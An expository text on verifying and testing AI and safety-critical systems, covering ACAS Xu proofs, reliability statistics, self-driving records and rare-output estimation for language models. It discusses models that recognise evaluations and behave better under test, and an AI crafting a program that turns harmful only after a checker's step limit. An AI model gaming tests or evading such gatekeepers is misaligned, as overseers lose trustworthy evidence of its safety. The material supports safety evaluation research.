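If its calculations are correct, the proof of property 3 has no δ, because it does not depend on a random sample, and no ε, because it allows no exceptions. This matters most for rare inputs. If we drew the five inputs uniformly from their full ranges, only about one draw in 40 million would fall in the region that property 3 covers. A test on 26,500 such draws would almost certainly miss that region, and a network could violate the property everywhere in it and still have an error rate far below one in a million.

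The proof also holds when an attacker chooses the inputs, because no input in the region violates the property. It holds under distribution shift too, as long as the inputs stay within the stated limits. But it does not cover an intruder at 1,499 feet, or one at 1,600 feet that a faulty sensor reports as being at 2,000. A probabilistic bound can be more informative about such cases because it covers the whole source of inputs, though only on average.

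The property can also be wrong. Property 2 was false for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is already far away.

### A proved property and a collision

Property 3 holds, but it does little to prevent collisions because it rules out an absurd piece of advice at a point where no advice can help. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet without vertical separation as a near mid-air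 collision. By this measure, if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in the region ends in a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

A useful safety property has to cover the whole encounter, because the network gives new advice every second, the aircraft turns, and its new position determines the next input. Bak and Tran analysed this loop by working backwards from all possible near collisions. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory, kept only the positions at which the network would have given that advisory, and repeated the step. If the search runs out of earlier positions, no encounter can lead to a near collision. If it reaches a position where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, the system has failed to prevent a near collision.

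To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. They also assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. Even so, they could not prove safety over the full range of conditions. With finer rounding, they found encounters that lead to collisions even when the original networks run without rounding. When they restricted the ownship's speed, they could prove the rounded version safe. Katz and colleagues had proved property 3 for these same networks.

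### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, presents a general framework with the same three elements as Bak and Tran's analysis. A *specification* defines which outcomes are unacceptable, a *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. For Bak and Tran, the specification is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. The world model consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about sensors and the intruder, and the verifier is the backward search.

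In spite of its name, the approach does not always require a strict guarantee. The world model can include chance, such as random gusts of wind. The specification can then limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out, for example

Pr [ near collision during a flight ] ≤ 0.000001.

A verifier might strictly prove this inequality for the model, even though the inequality concerns a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker verifiers, and rank them by the strength of the evidence they provide. A strong verifier produces a proof that another program can check. A weaker one only produces an estimate of the probability that converges to the true value at a known rate. The lowest level provides no quantitative guarantee. The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme along these lines, and the goal in the programme's January 2024 thesis is likewise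 a quantified limit on risk rather than certainty.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of this approach, argues that we cannot expect strong proofs about the harms that matter most. A proof applies to symbols, and it holds for the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. Engineers have good equations for aircraft flight, but a proof that a DNA synthesizer will never help anyone make a dangerous pathogen would seem to require a model of how unfamiliar sequences behave in living cells and human bodies, and of what customers do with the product. A proof that a highly capable AI system cannot escape human control would require a model of the people it might deceive.

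Defenders reply that this objection rests on too strict a standard. The framework requires a known limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero, and it accepts several kinds of evidence for that limit. They add that an ambitious goal is useful even if nobody fully reaches it, because researchers can judge existing methods against it.

Dickson doubts that weaker guarantees would help. A 1% chance that a synthesizer produces a pathogen is far too high when a single failure could be disastrous and people are trying to cause one. He also expects a proof with 50% confidence to need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%, since both have to represent the same parts of the world. He thinks that if researchers settle for the lower levels of the framework, the results will look much like existing safety methods.

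The defenders are right that the framework allows probabilities, but a probability calculated from a model doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million according to the model, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out some important route to harm. The overall risk can then be slightly more than 1%, and a stricter proof about the same model would hardly reduce it. Bak and Tran make an omission of this kind by assuming that the intruder flies straight, though they state the assumption openly.

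A more conservative model can reduce the problem. It could allow every path that an aircraft can physically fly, rather than predict the intruder's path, and a proof would then cover all of them. But with so many paths allowed, there may be no controller that anyone can prove safe.

A narrower specification can also make a detailed model unnecessary, contrary to Dickson's expectation. To prove that a synthesizer never prints a sequence from a fixed list of known pathogens, we need a model of the machine but not of the human body. The proof would be strong and useful, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. In a related proposal, the system calculates a limit on the probability of harm before each action, which replaces the proof in advance. A later section discusses whether anyone can write a specification for human values as a whole.

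### Can any procedure certify every safe program?

Four unreviewed preprints from 2025 and 2026 go further than Dickson and claim that mathematics makes complete verification impossible or infeasible. The clearest argument is in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). He imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The one forbidden action is opening a safe, and a program counts as safe if it never does this. The gatekeeper has unlimited time to read the code, but must support each approval with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

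Take any computer program M and any input w. We can write a second program that simulates M on w, opens the safe if the simulation stops, and takes no other action. This second program is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. If the gatekeeper could confirm every safe program, it could also confirm every case in which a program runs forever. We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. By running both checks at once, we could determine whether any program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

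No one knows how to prove whether some short programs are safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century.

A gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but no length of observation can confirm that a program will never open it.

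A time limit makes the question answerable. If only the first million steps count, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that the gatekeeper cannot always be much faster than this. An opponent can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper answers well before the limit, the program still has time to make that answer wrong. A gatekeeper that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long to answer as the program is allowed to run.

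The halting argument does not apply to a single calculation by an ACAS Xu network, because the calculation always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A verifier can in principle determine whether any linear property of such a network holds, but this can take exponential time. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the situation in the theorem.

The other three preprints add less. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, or as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. The proof by Katz and colleagues already implies this for ReLU networks, but it describes the worst case, and Reluplex still proved property 3 in minutes per network. Yao also argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction: we train systems because we cannot list all the rules they should follow, but safe training would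 require examples that only a complete list could provide. PAC bounds show, however, that a learner can do well on most new inputs without examples that cover them all. The remaining errors may be in rare and important cases, which is a serious problem but not a contradiction.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of a record of an AI system's behaviour by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. His theorem states that a fixed proof system cannot prove "this record complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n" once n is large enough. He concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove compliance, and the obstacle in the theorem is proving the claim about complexity. Suppose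 a policy requires only that the first bit of each record be 0. Half of all records comply, including extremely complex ones, and a program that reads one bit can certify all of them.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system that modifies itself, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. He also concludes that safety can be certified to persist only in a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which seems too strong. A robot could be designed to accept an update only if it comes with a proof that the robot's arm will still stay below a certain speed. Its behaviour could then change many times while that property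 remained in force. The robot would have to reject some harmless updates because nobody could supply a proof, which would make it less adaptable without reducing its safety.

### Programs designed for proof

The same reply applies to the halting argument. Every gatekeeper of this kind misses some safe programs, but the program we want to use need not be one of them. A developer can choose to use only designs that are easy to verify. Pérez-Acle makes this point himself in 2026. A gatekeeper needs only a list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones, and a reliable way to check whether a program is on the list.

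Some systems already work this way. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits small extension programs only if it can establish that they are safe. With *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof of its safety. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the system receiving it only has to check it. The system can accept programs from an untrusted or highly capable author because it never runs one without a valid proof.

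But the gatekeeper also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small machines, using a simple rule that admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden action anywhere. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More sophisticated rules would admit more of the safe machines.

He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among those whose status he could establish, running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. This suggests that the difficult programs in his theorems are rare in a random sample. But an AI system trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would not choose one at random, and could write one that does nothing harmful until step 129.

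The choice of requirement can also make proof easier. "Never send data to an outside address" covers everything a program might do in the future, whereas "obtain a signed approval before the first transfer" describes an event that leaves a finite record. Pérez-Acle recommends the second form where possible, because later behaviour cannot undo the evidence. But a signed approval is only a proxy for a harmless transfer, and the person who signs may be mistaken.

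It is unclear how much designing for proof can achieve for large neural networks. Ordinary training selects a network for its performance and does not ensure that a short proof of its safety exists or that anyone could find one. Developers can put a small, verified program between the network and its surroundings, so that the proof has to cover only the actions the program allows. An ACAS Xu network could then give any advice, and a simpler controller would override it whenever a collision became possible. That controller would still need a correct model of how aircraft move, and it would have to act long before the intruder was 1,800 feet away.

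## A record of tests without a failure

When no proof is available, developers have to rely on tests. The best possible result is a long series of tests without a failure, and simple arithmetic shows how strong a claim that record supports.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

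p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, a million give three in a million, and a billion give three in a billion. In each case the bound still allows an average of three failures over as many uses as there were tests. If a service answers a billion requests a day, even a billion clean tests leave room for three failures a day. (The next section deals with methods for estimating rates too low for sampling to reach.)

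A test record without failures gives a tighter bound on the error rate than Hoeffding's inequality does. If the dog program labelled all 26,500 test photographs correctly, the bound on its error rate at 99% confidence would be 0.017%, whereas the inequality gives a margin of one percentage point. At the same confidence, 459 photographs without a mistake are enough to establish an error rate below 1%. In a series of n tests, one mistake raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. But a developer who repeats the series until it comes out clean, and reports only the last one, has shown very little. A system with a failure rate of 3/n has a 64% chance of producing at least one clean series in twenty attempts.

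### Software for aircraft

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists some of the failure rates required of such software. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and for a processor in urban trains it is one in a trillion. A system that just meets the aircraft requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

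Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated test times for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, establishing the target at 95% confidence requires three times as long without a failure.

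Testing faster than real time can help if the system rarely receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives one input a month. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a quadrillion (10^15).

Developers could instead find and repair faults, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. But frequent faults appear first, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs, assuming that the trend would continue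 indefinitely. Even with that assumption, the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

### What a clean record predicts

The 95% in the rule of three describes the testing procedure, but an engineer may want to know how likely this particular system is to keep working. That takes a prior. Littlewood and Strigini start with one that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, it gives

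Pr [ no failure in the next t hours ] = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of getting through the next 10,000 is only 9%. We can be 95% sure about only the next 53 hours. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without one.

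Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But a short test adds little to what they know. In one example, an engineer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test. Nearly all of the engineer's confidence comes from the prior, so the engineer needs good grounds for that prior.

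A team's earlier successes are weak evidence that its next product will meet its target. If we start with no opinion about the team's methods and its first n products all succeed, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. It is also hard to know that the first ten succeeded, because confirming that they met such a strict target takes the same enormous running times.

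Redundancy reduces the risk of failure far more when the redundant parts fail independently, as Butler and Finelli point out. In one form of redundancy, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only three inputs in a trillion. At one calculation per second, the risk over an hour's flight is then about one in 100 million. If the failures aren't independent, the risk could be as high as 1%.

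Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two inputs in a million are hard, and each version fails on half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in a million. A majority vote among three versions is wrong on half of the hard inputs, so it also fails on one input in a million.

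Tests can reveal dependence between unreliable versions, as this experiment did, but they cannot rule it out between very reliable ones. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a hundred years of testing will probably not produce a joint failure.

### Miles without a driver

Self-driving cars made the same problem more widely known. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles such cars would have to drive to establish that they are safe. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, where there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

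| What the record has to show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

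*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the first row of the table, which uses the exact formula, or the other two figures for deaths, which assume nearly 100 deaths, enough for the approximation. But the objection is right for much safer cars. Without the requirement on detection, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that a car with 90% fewer deaths needs only 31 million miles to show that it is safer than a human. That is too few, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million.

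By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. These figures imply that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo may have been lucky, but a count of 3 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 8 on the average number of crashes over that distance, or 13% of the human figure.

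An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports this result for injuries in general. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles. They could not make this comparison for other companies, which do not have to disclose their mileage.

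The record is much weaker for deaths. Waymo's figures for the five cities add up to 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million in the table, and there has been at least one death. The Arizona news report *Data* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was then hit by another car and died. The human death rate includes such cases regardless of who caused them. If this was the only death, the 95% upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. With no deaths, the bound would have been 1.10.

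The number of deaths therefore cannot yet show that these cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but this is an inference from the fact that most things that prevent severe crashes also prevent deaths. The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

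### When the system changes

The rule of three applies to one fixed system, but Waymo has updated its software over the years it took to accumulate these miles. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again from zero after every change.

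Learned systems are often replaced by the time they have built up a long record without a failure. If a company's model answers 10 million requests a day and the company replaces it every 30 days, 300 million answers without a failure give a bound of one failure in 100 million, but only on the day the company withdraws the model. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program. Further training can alter every parameter of a neural network, and nobody has a general method for determining which of its behaviours have stayed the same.

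We could treat the series of versions as a test of the development process instead. But then each version counts as one trial, however many miles it drives. After twelve good versions, the formula for past successes gives a 7% chance that the next one is bad. Engineers who know that an update is small and harmless can be more confident, but that confidence comes from what they know about the update.

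### When a test differs from use

Distribution shift weakens a test record just as it weakens an error bound, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a result for another. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they add that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that judges the results. If the judging program misses some kind of failure, even a billion clean tests give no information about how often that failure happens.

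Language models add a further difficulty because their behaviour can depend on signs that an input is a test. Researchers call the ability to detect such signs *evaluation awareness*. Since 2025, several research groups and AI developers have reported that leading models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models' written reasoning has also included statements that they are probably being tested.

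Recognition alone does not spoil the statistics, since a model might behave in the same way whether or not it recognizes the test. But if it behaves better when it does, only the unrecognized tests tell us about ordinary use. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognizes, and assume that it never fails those. The 95% bound on its failure rate in ordinary use then becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n).

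If a model passes a million tests but recognizes 99% of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. If it recognizes all of them, the tests give no bound, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Testers also cannot reliably measure how many of the tests a model recognizes, because it may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

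Testers can reduce r by taking their inputs from records of real use. This works well for ordinary requests but badly for the most dangerous actions. No responsible tester would give a model a real chance to attack a power grid, so the test has to use a simulation, which will differ from reality in some way that a capable model might notice.

### Evidence about the design

Engineers rely on more than test records. They trust a new bridge because they understand why it stands up, and knowledge of how a system works might justify a strong prior where testing cannot.

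Littlewood and Strigini accept part of this reply in their 2011 article. They argue that good development practice is evidence that a program contains no faults, and they call the probability of this the program's *probability of perfection*. Unlike a low failure rate, this probability limits the chance of failure however long people use the program. If a program has a 95% chance of containing no faults, it has at least a 95% chance of never failing.

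Passing tests can make us more confident that a program is perfect, but only if any fault would probably have shown up in them. Suppose we are 90% sure that a program is perfect, and that if it isn't, it fails once in a thousand uses. After 10,000 clean tests, we can be more than 99.999% sure. But if the possible fault appears only once in a billion uses, the same tests leave us about 90% sure.

Good design can make the evidence easier to obtain. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends systems with few interacting components whose failures are simple to model. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an architecture that leads to a simple formula for the risk. In the basic case, a complex main system has a simple backup. The lowest failure rate that British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical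 software was one in 10,000 demands. Suppose that the main system fails at that rate and that there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup fails every time the main system does, the combined risk is one in a million per demand.

Multiplying the two figures is more defensible here than it was for the three versions of one program. A hard input can make two imperfect programs fail together, but it cannot affect whether the backup contains a fault. The calculation can still be wrong if both parts implement the same mistaken specification.

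The simple controller that could override an ACAS Xu network is a backup of this kind. Comparable evidence about a neural network itself is harder to get. Researchers can examine its internal computations and may find a dangerous mechanism that tests missed. A known weakness can rightly outweigh a clean record. In May 2026, *Data* reports, Waymo stopped driving on freeways to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

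Establishing that a network has no dangerous mechanism is much harder than finding one, and it requires a record of how often the inspection method is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proved property of software turns out to be false. If there is a 10% chance that a network contains a dangerous mechanism, and inspection misses one in ten such mechanisms, a clean inspection reduces the chance to about 1%. That is a useful reduction, but 1% is still 10 million times the one-in-a-billion limit that aircraft software has to meet for each hour of flight.

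## Estimates of rare harmful outputs from language models

By the rule of three, a developer needs about three billion clean tests to show with 95% confidence that a language model fails at most once in a billion requests. Some researchers therefore try to estimate such small probabilities from far fewer runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this *low-probability estimation*. The problem starts with a trained model M, a formally specified distribution D of inputs, and a rule C that gives an output the value 1 if it is of the unwanted kind and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

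Pr over inputs x from D [ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. With 65,000 samples, the observed failure rate will almost certainly be zero whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in a billion billion.

A computer must be able to apply both D and C, but they need not be simple. D could be a program that writes prompts, and C could be a second model's answer when asked whether a piece of code contains a bug.

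### Importance sampling

Suppose an input consists of six random digits and a model fails only on 777777. The failure rate is one in a million, so 6,400 ordinary samples have less than a 1% chance of including a failure. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the difference.

For example, a new sampler could choose a 7 with probability 1/2 at each position and every other digit with probability 1/18. It produces 777777 once in 64 draws on average, or about 100 times in 6,400. Each of these failures gets the weight

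ordinary probability / new probability = (1/1,000,000) / (1/64) = 0.000064.

The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of draws. Here it is 100 × 0.000064 / 6,400, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. As long as the new sampler can produce every failing input, the method is *unbiased*, meaning its estimates are right on average.

An unbiased estimate does not bound the true rate, however. Suppose the model also fails on every input that starts with 3333, which raises the true rate to 101 in a million. The new sampler produces such an input about once in 105,000 draws. In 94% of runs, all 6,400 draws will miss these failures, and the estimate will stay near one in a million, about a hundred times too low. Nothing in those draws would reveal the error. In the other 6% of runs, one draw with a very large weight usually makes the estimate too high,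 sometimes by a factor of 50.

A different sampler helps only if its designer knows something about where the failures are. Any sampler that produces some inputs more often must produce others less often, and those may include the inputs that cause undiscovered failures. Without further assumptions, n draws from another distribution therefore can't bound undiscovered failures more tightly than n ordinary tests can.

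### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling also requires finding inputs that cause failures. *Activation extrapolation* avoids this by examining the numbers a network calculates on ordinary inputs. At its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In Wu and Hilton's setting, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and the rare event is that it outputs a particular target token.

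The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the average gap is five times their standard deviation, the fitted distribution gives the target token a probability of about three in ten million. But a sample of ordinary inputs provides little evidence about whether the gaps still follow a normal distribution so far from their average.

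Wu and Hilton developed a second version, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), which has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each one, record the vector of activations from which the model calculates its logits.
2. Choose a direction in the space of these vectors that leads towards the target token.
3. Split each vector into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*, so that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated across the sample.
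4. Combine the *a* of every input with the *b* of every input, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
5. Calculate the share of synthetic vectors that give the target token the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs, this produces about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when *a* and *b* are both unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 10,000. The sample will contain about six or seven inputs with a large *a* and six or seven with a large *b*, but probably none with both. If *a* and *b* are independent, the combinations correctly give a probability of about one in 100 million.

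But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If one in a hundred inputs with a large *a* also has a large *b*, the true probability is one in a million, a hundred times the estimate. The original sample would have a 6% chance of including an input where both are large, so the researcher would probably not notice. The estimate can also be too high, if a large *a* makes a large *b* less likely. QLD therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true probability.

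### A test with known answers

To compare these methods, Wu and Hilton needed rare events whose probabilities they could still measure. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

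They tested two forms of importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other changes whole inputs step by step, favouring those with a high logit for the target. Both were more accurate than QLD. The method based on the normal distribution was the least accurate, barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The first form did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

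This order depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, their loss is

r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer looking for a real rare failure doesn't have those probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

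The events were also much simpler than real harms. A developer worried about a single token could block it, whereas a harmful plan may span thousands of tokens and several actions.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu use another method to estimate the probability of events that ordinary samples never include. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be the last of nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten once the previous one has happened. A researcher can estimate each stage's probability from a moderate sample and multiply the estimates.

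Their method adapts *adaptive multilevel splitting* to the activations of a language model. It starts with synthetic activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to activations on ordinary inputs. Each vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. At each stage, the method sets a higher threshold, discards the vectors that score below it and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a vector's score below the threshold. The stages continue until the threshold is high enough that the target token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of vectors that passed each threshold.

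Parulekar and Liu also introduce a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. It is a *proper* scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting an honest estimate. One parameter controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and matched QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it usually overestimated.

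QLD tends to overestimate, so we might prefer it for an audit of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound and can still be far too low for the event that matters. The benchmark is also imprecise at the lowest probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error of its "true" value is almost half the value itself.

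Parulekar and Liu describe their method as risk estimation, not formal certification of safety. The fitted distribution may be wrong far from ordinary activations, and some of the synthetic vectors may not correspond to any possible text. If an unusual kind of prompt produces activations that are practically impossible under the fitted distribution, the method will miss it, however many stages it uses.

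### Rare replies to a single request

In the methods so far, the input is random and the model's response to it is fixed. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a given request leads to a harmful answer.

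They first sent 313 harmful requests to five publicly available models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They checked the answer each model gave when it always chose the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random answers to each request. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
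|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If the judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never led to harm would still have a 63% chance of being counted in the last column. The figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least for Olmo's answers.

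Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer samples by making a less safe version of the model, shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the less safe version. If the less safe version writes an answer once in a thousand times and the original once in ten million, the weight is 0.0001. They also keep the less safe version close to the original, because large differences make the weights, and therefore the estimates, vary more.

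The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But the check used only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to measure probabilities much below one in 10,000, and it left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. We therefore can't use it to judge the accuracy of the paper's far lower estimates, such as five in a trillion for a request to Phi-4.

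As with the six digits, the less safe version has to be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. This makes every answer possible, but not necessarily common enough to appear in the samples. A version that complies more openly with harmful requests may be no more likely to give a friendly answer with a subtly wrong drug dose. If the original sometimes gives such answers, the samples could miss this kind of failure. The judge could also fail to recognize these answers as harmful, and then more samples wouldn't help.

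An estimate for one request may also be inaccurate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording.

### From a small evaluation to deployment

A developer usually wants to know about the requests that users will send, not just those in a test. Suppose that F(τ) is the share of requests for which the probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. If n future requests come independently from the same source, then

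Pr [ at least one of the n requests has a probability above τ ] = 1 − F(τ)^n.

If one request in 10,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, an evaluation of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including such a request. A service that receives 100,000 requests will almost certainly get several. The developer therefore has to estimate how common these requests are from an evaluation that probably contains none.

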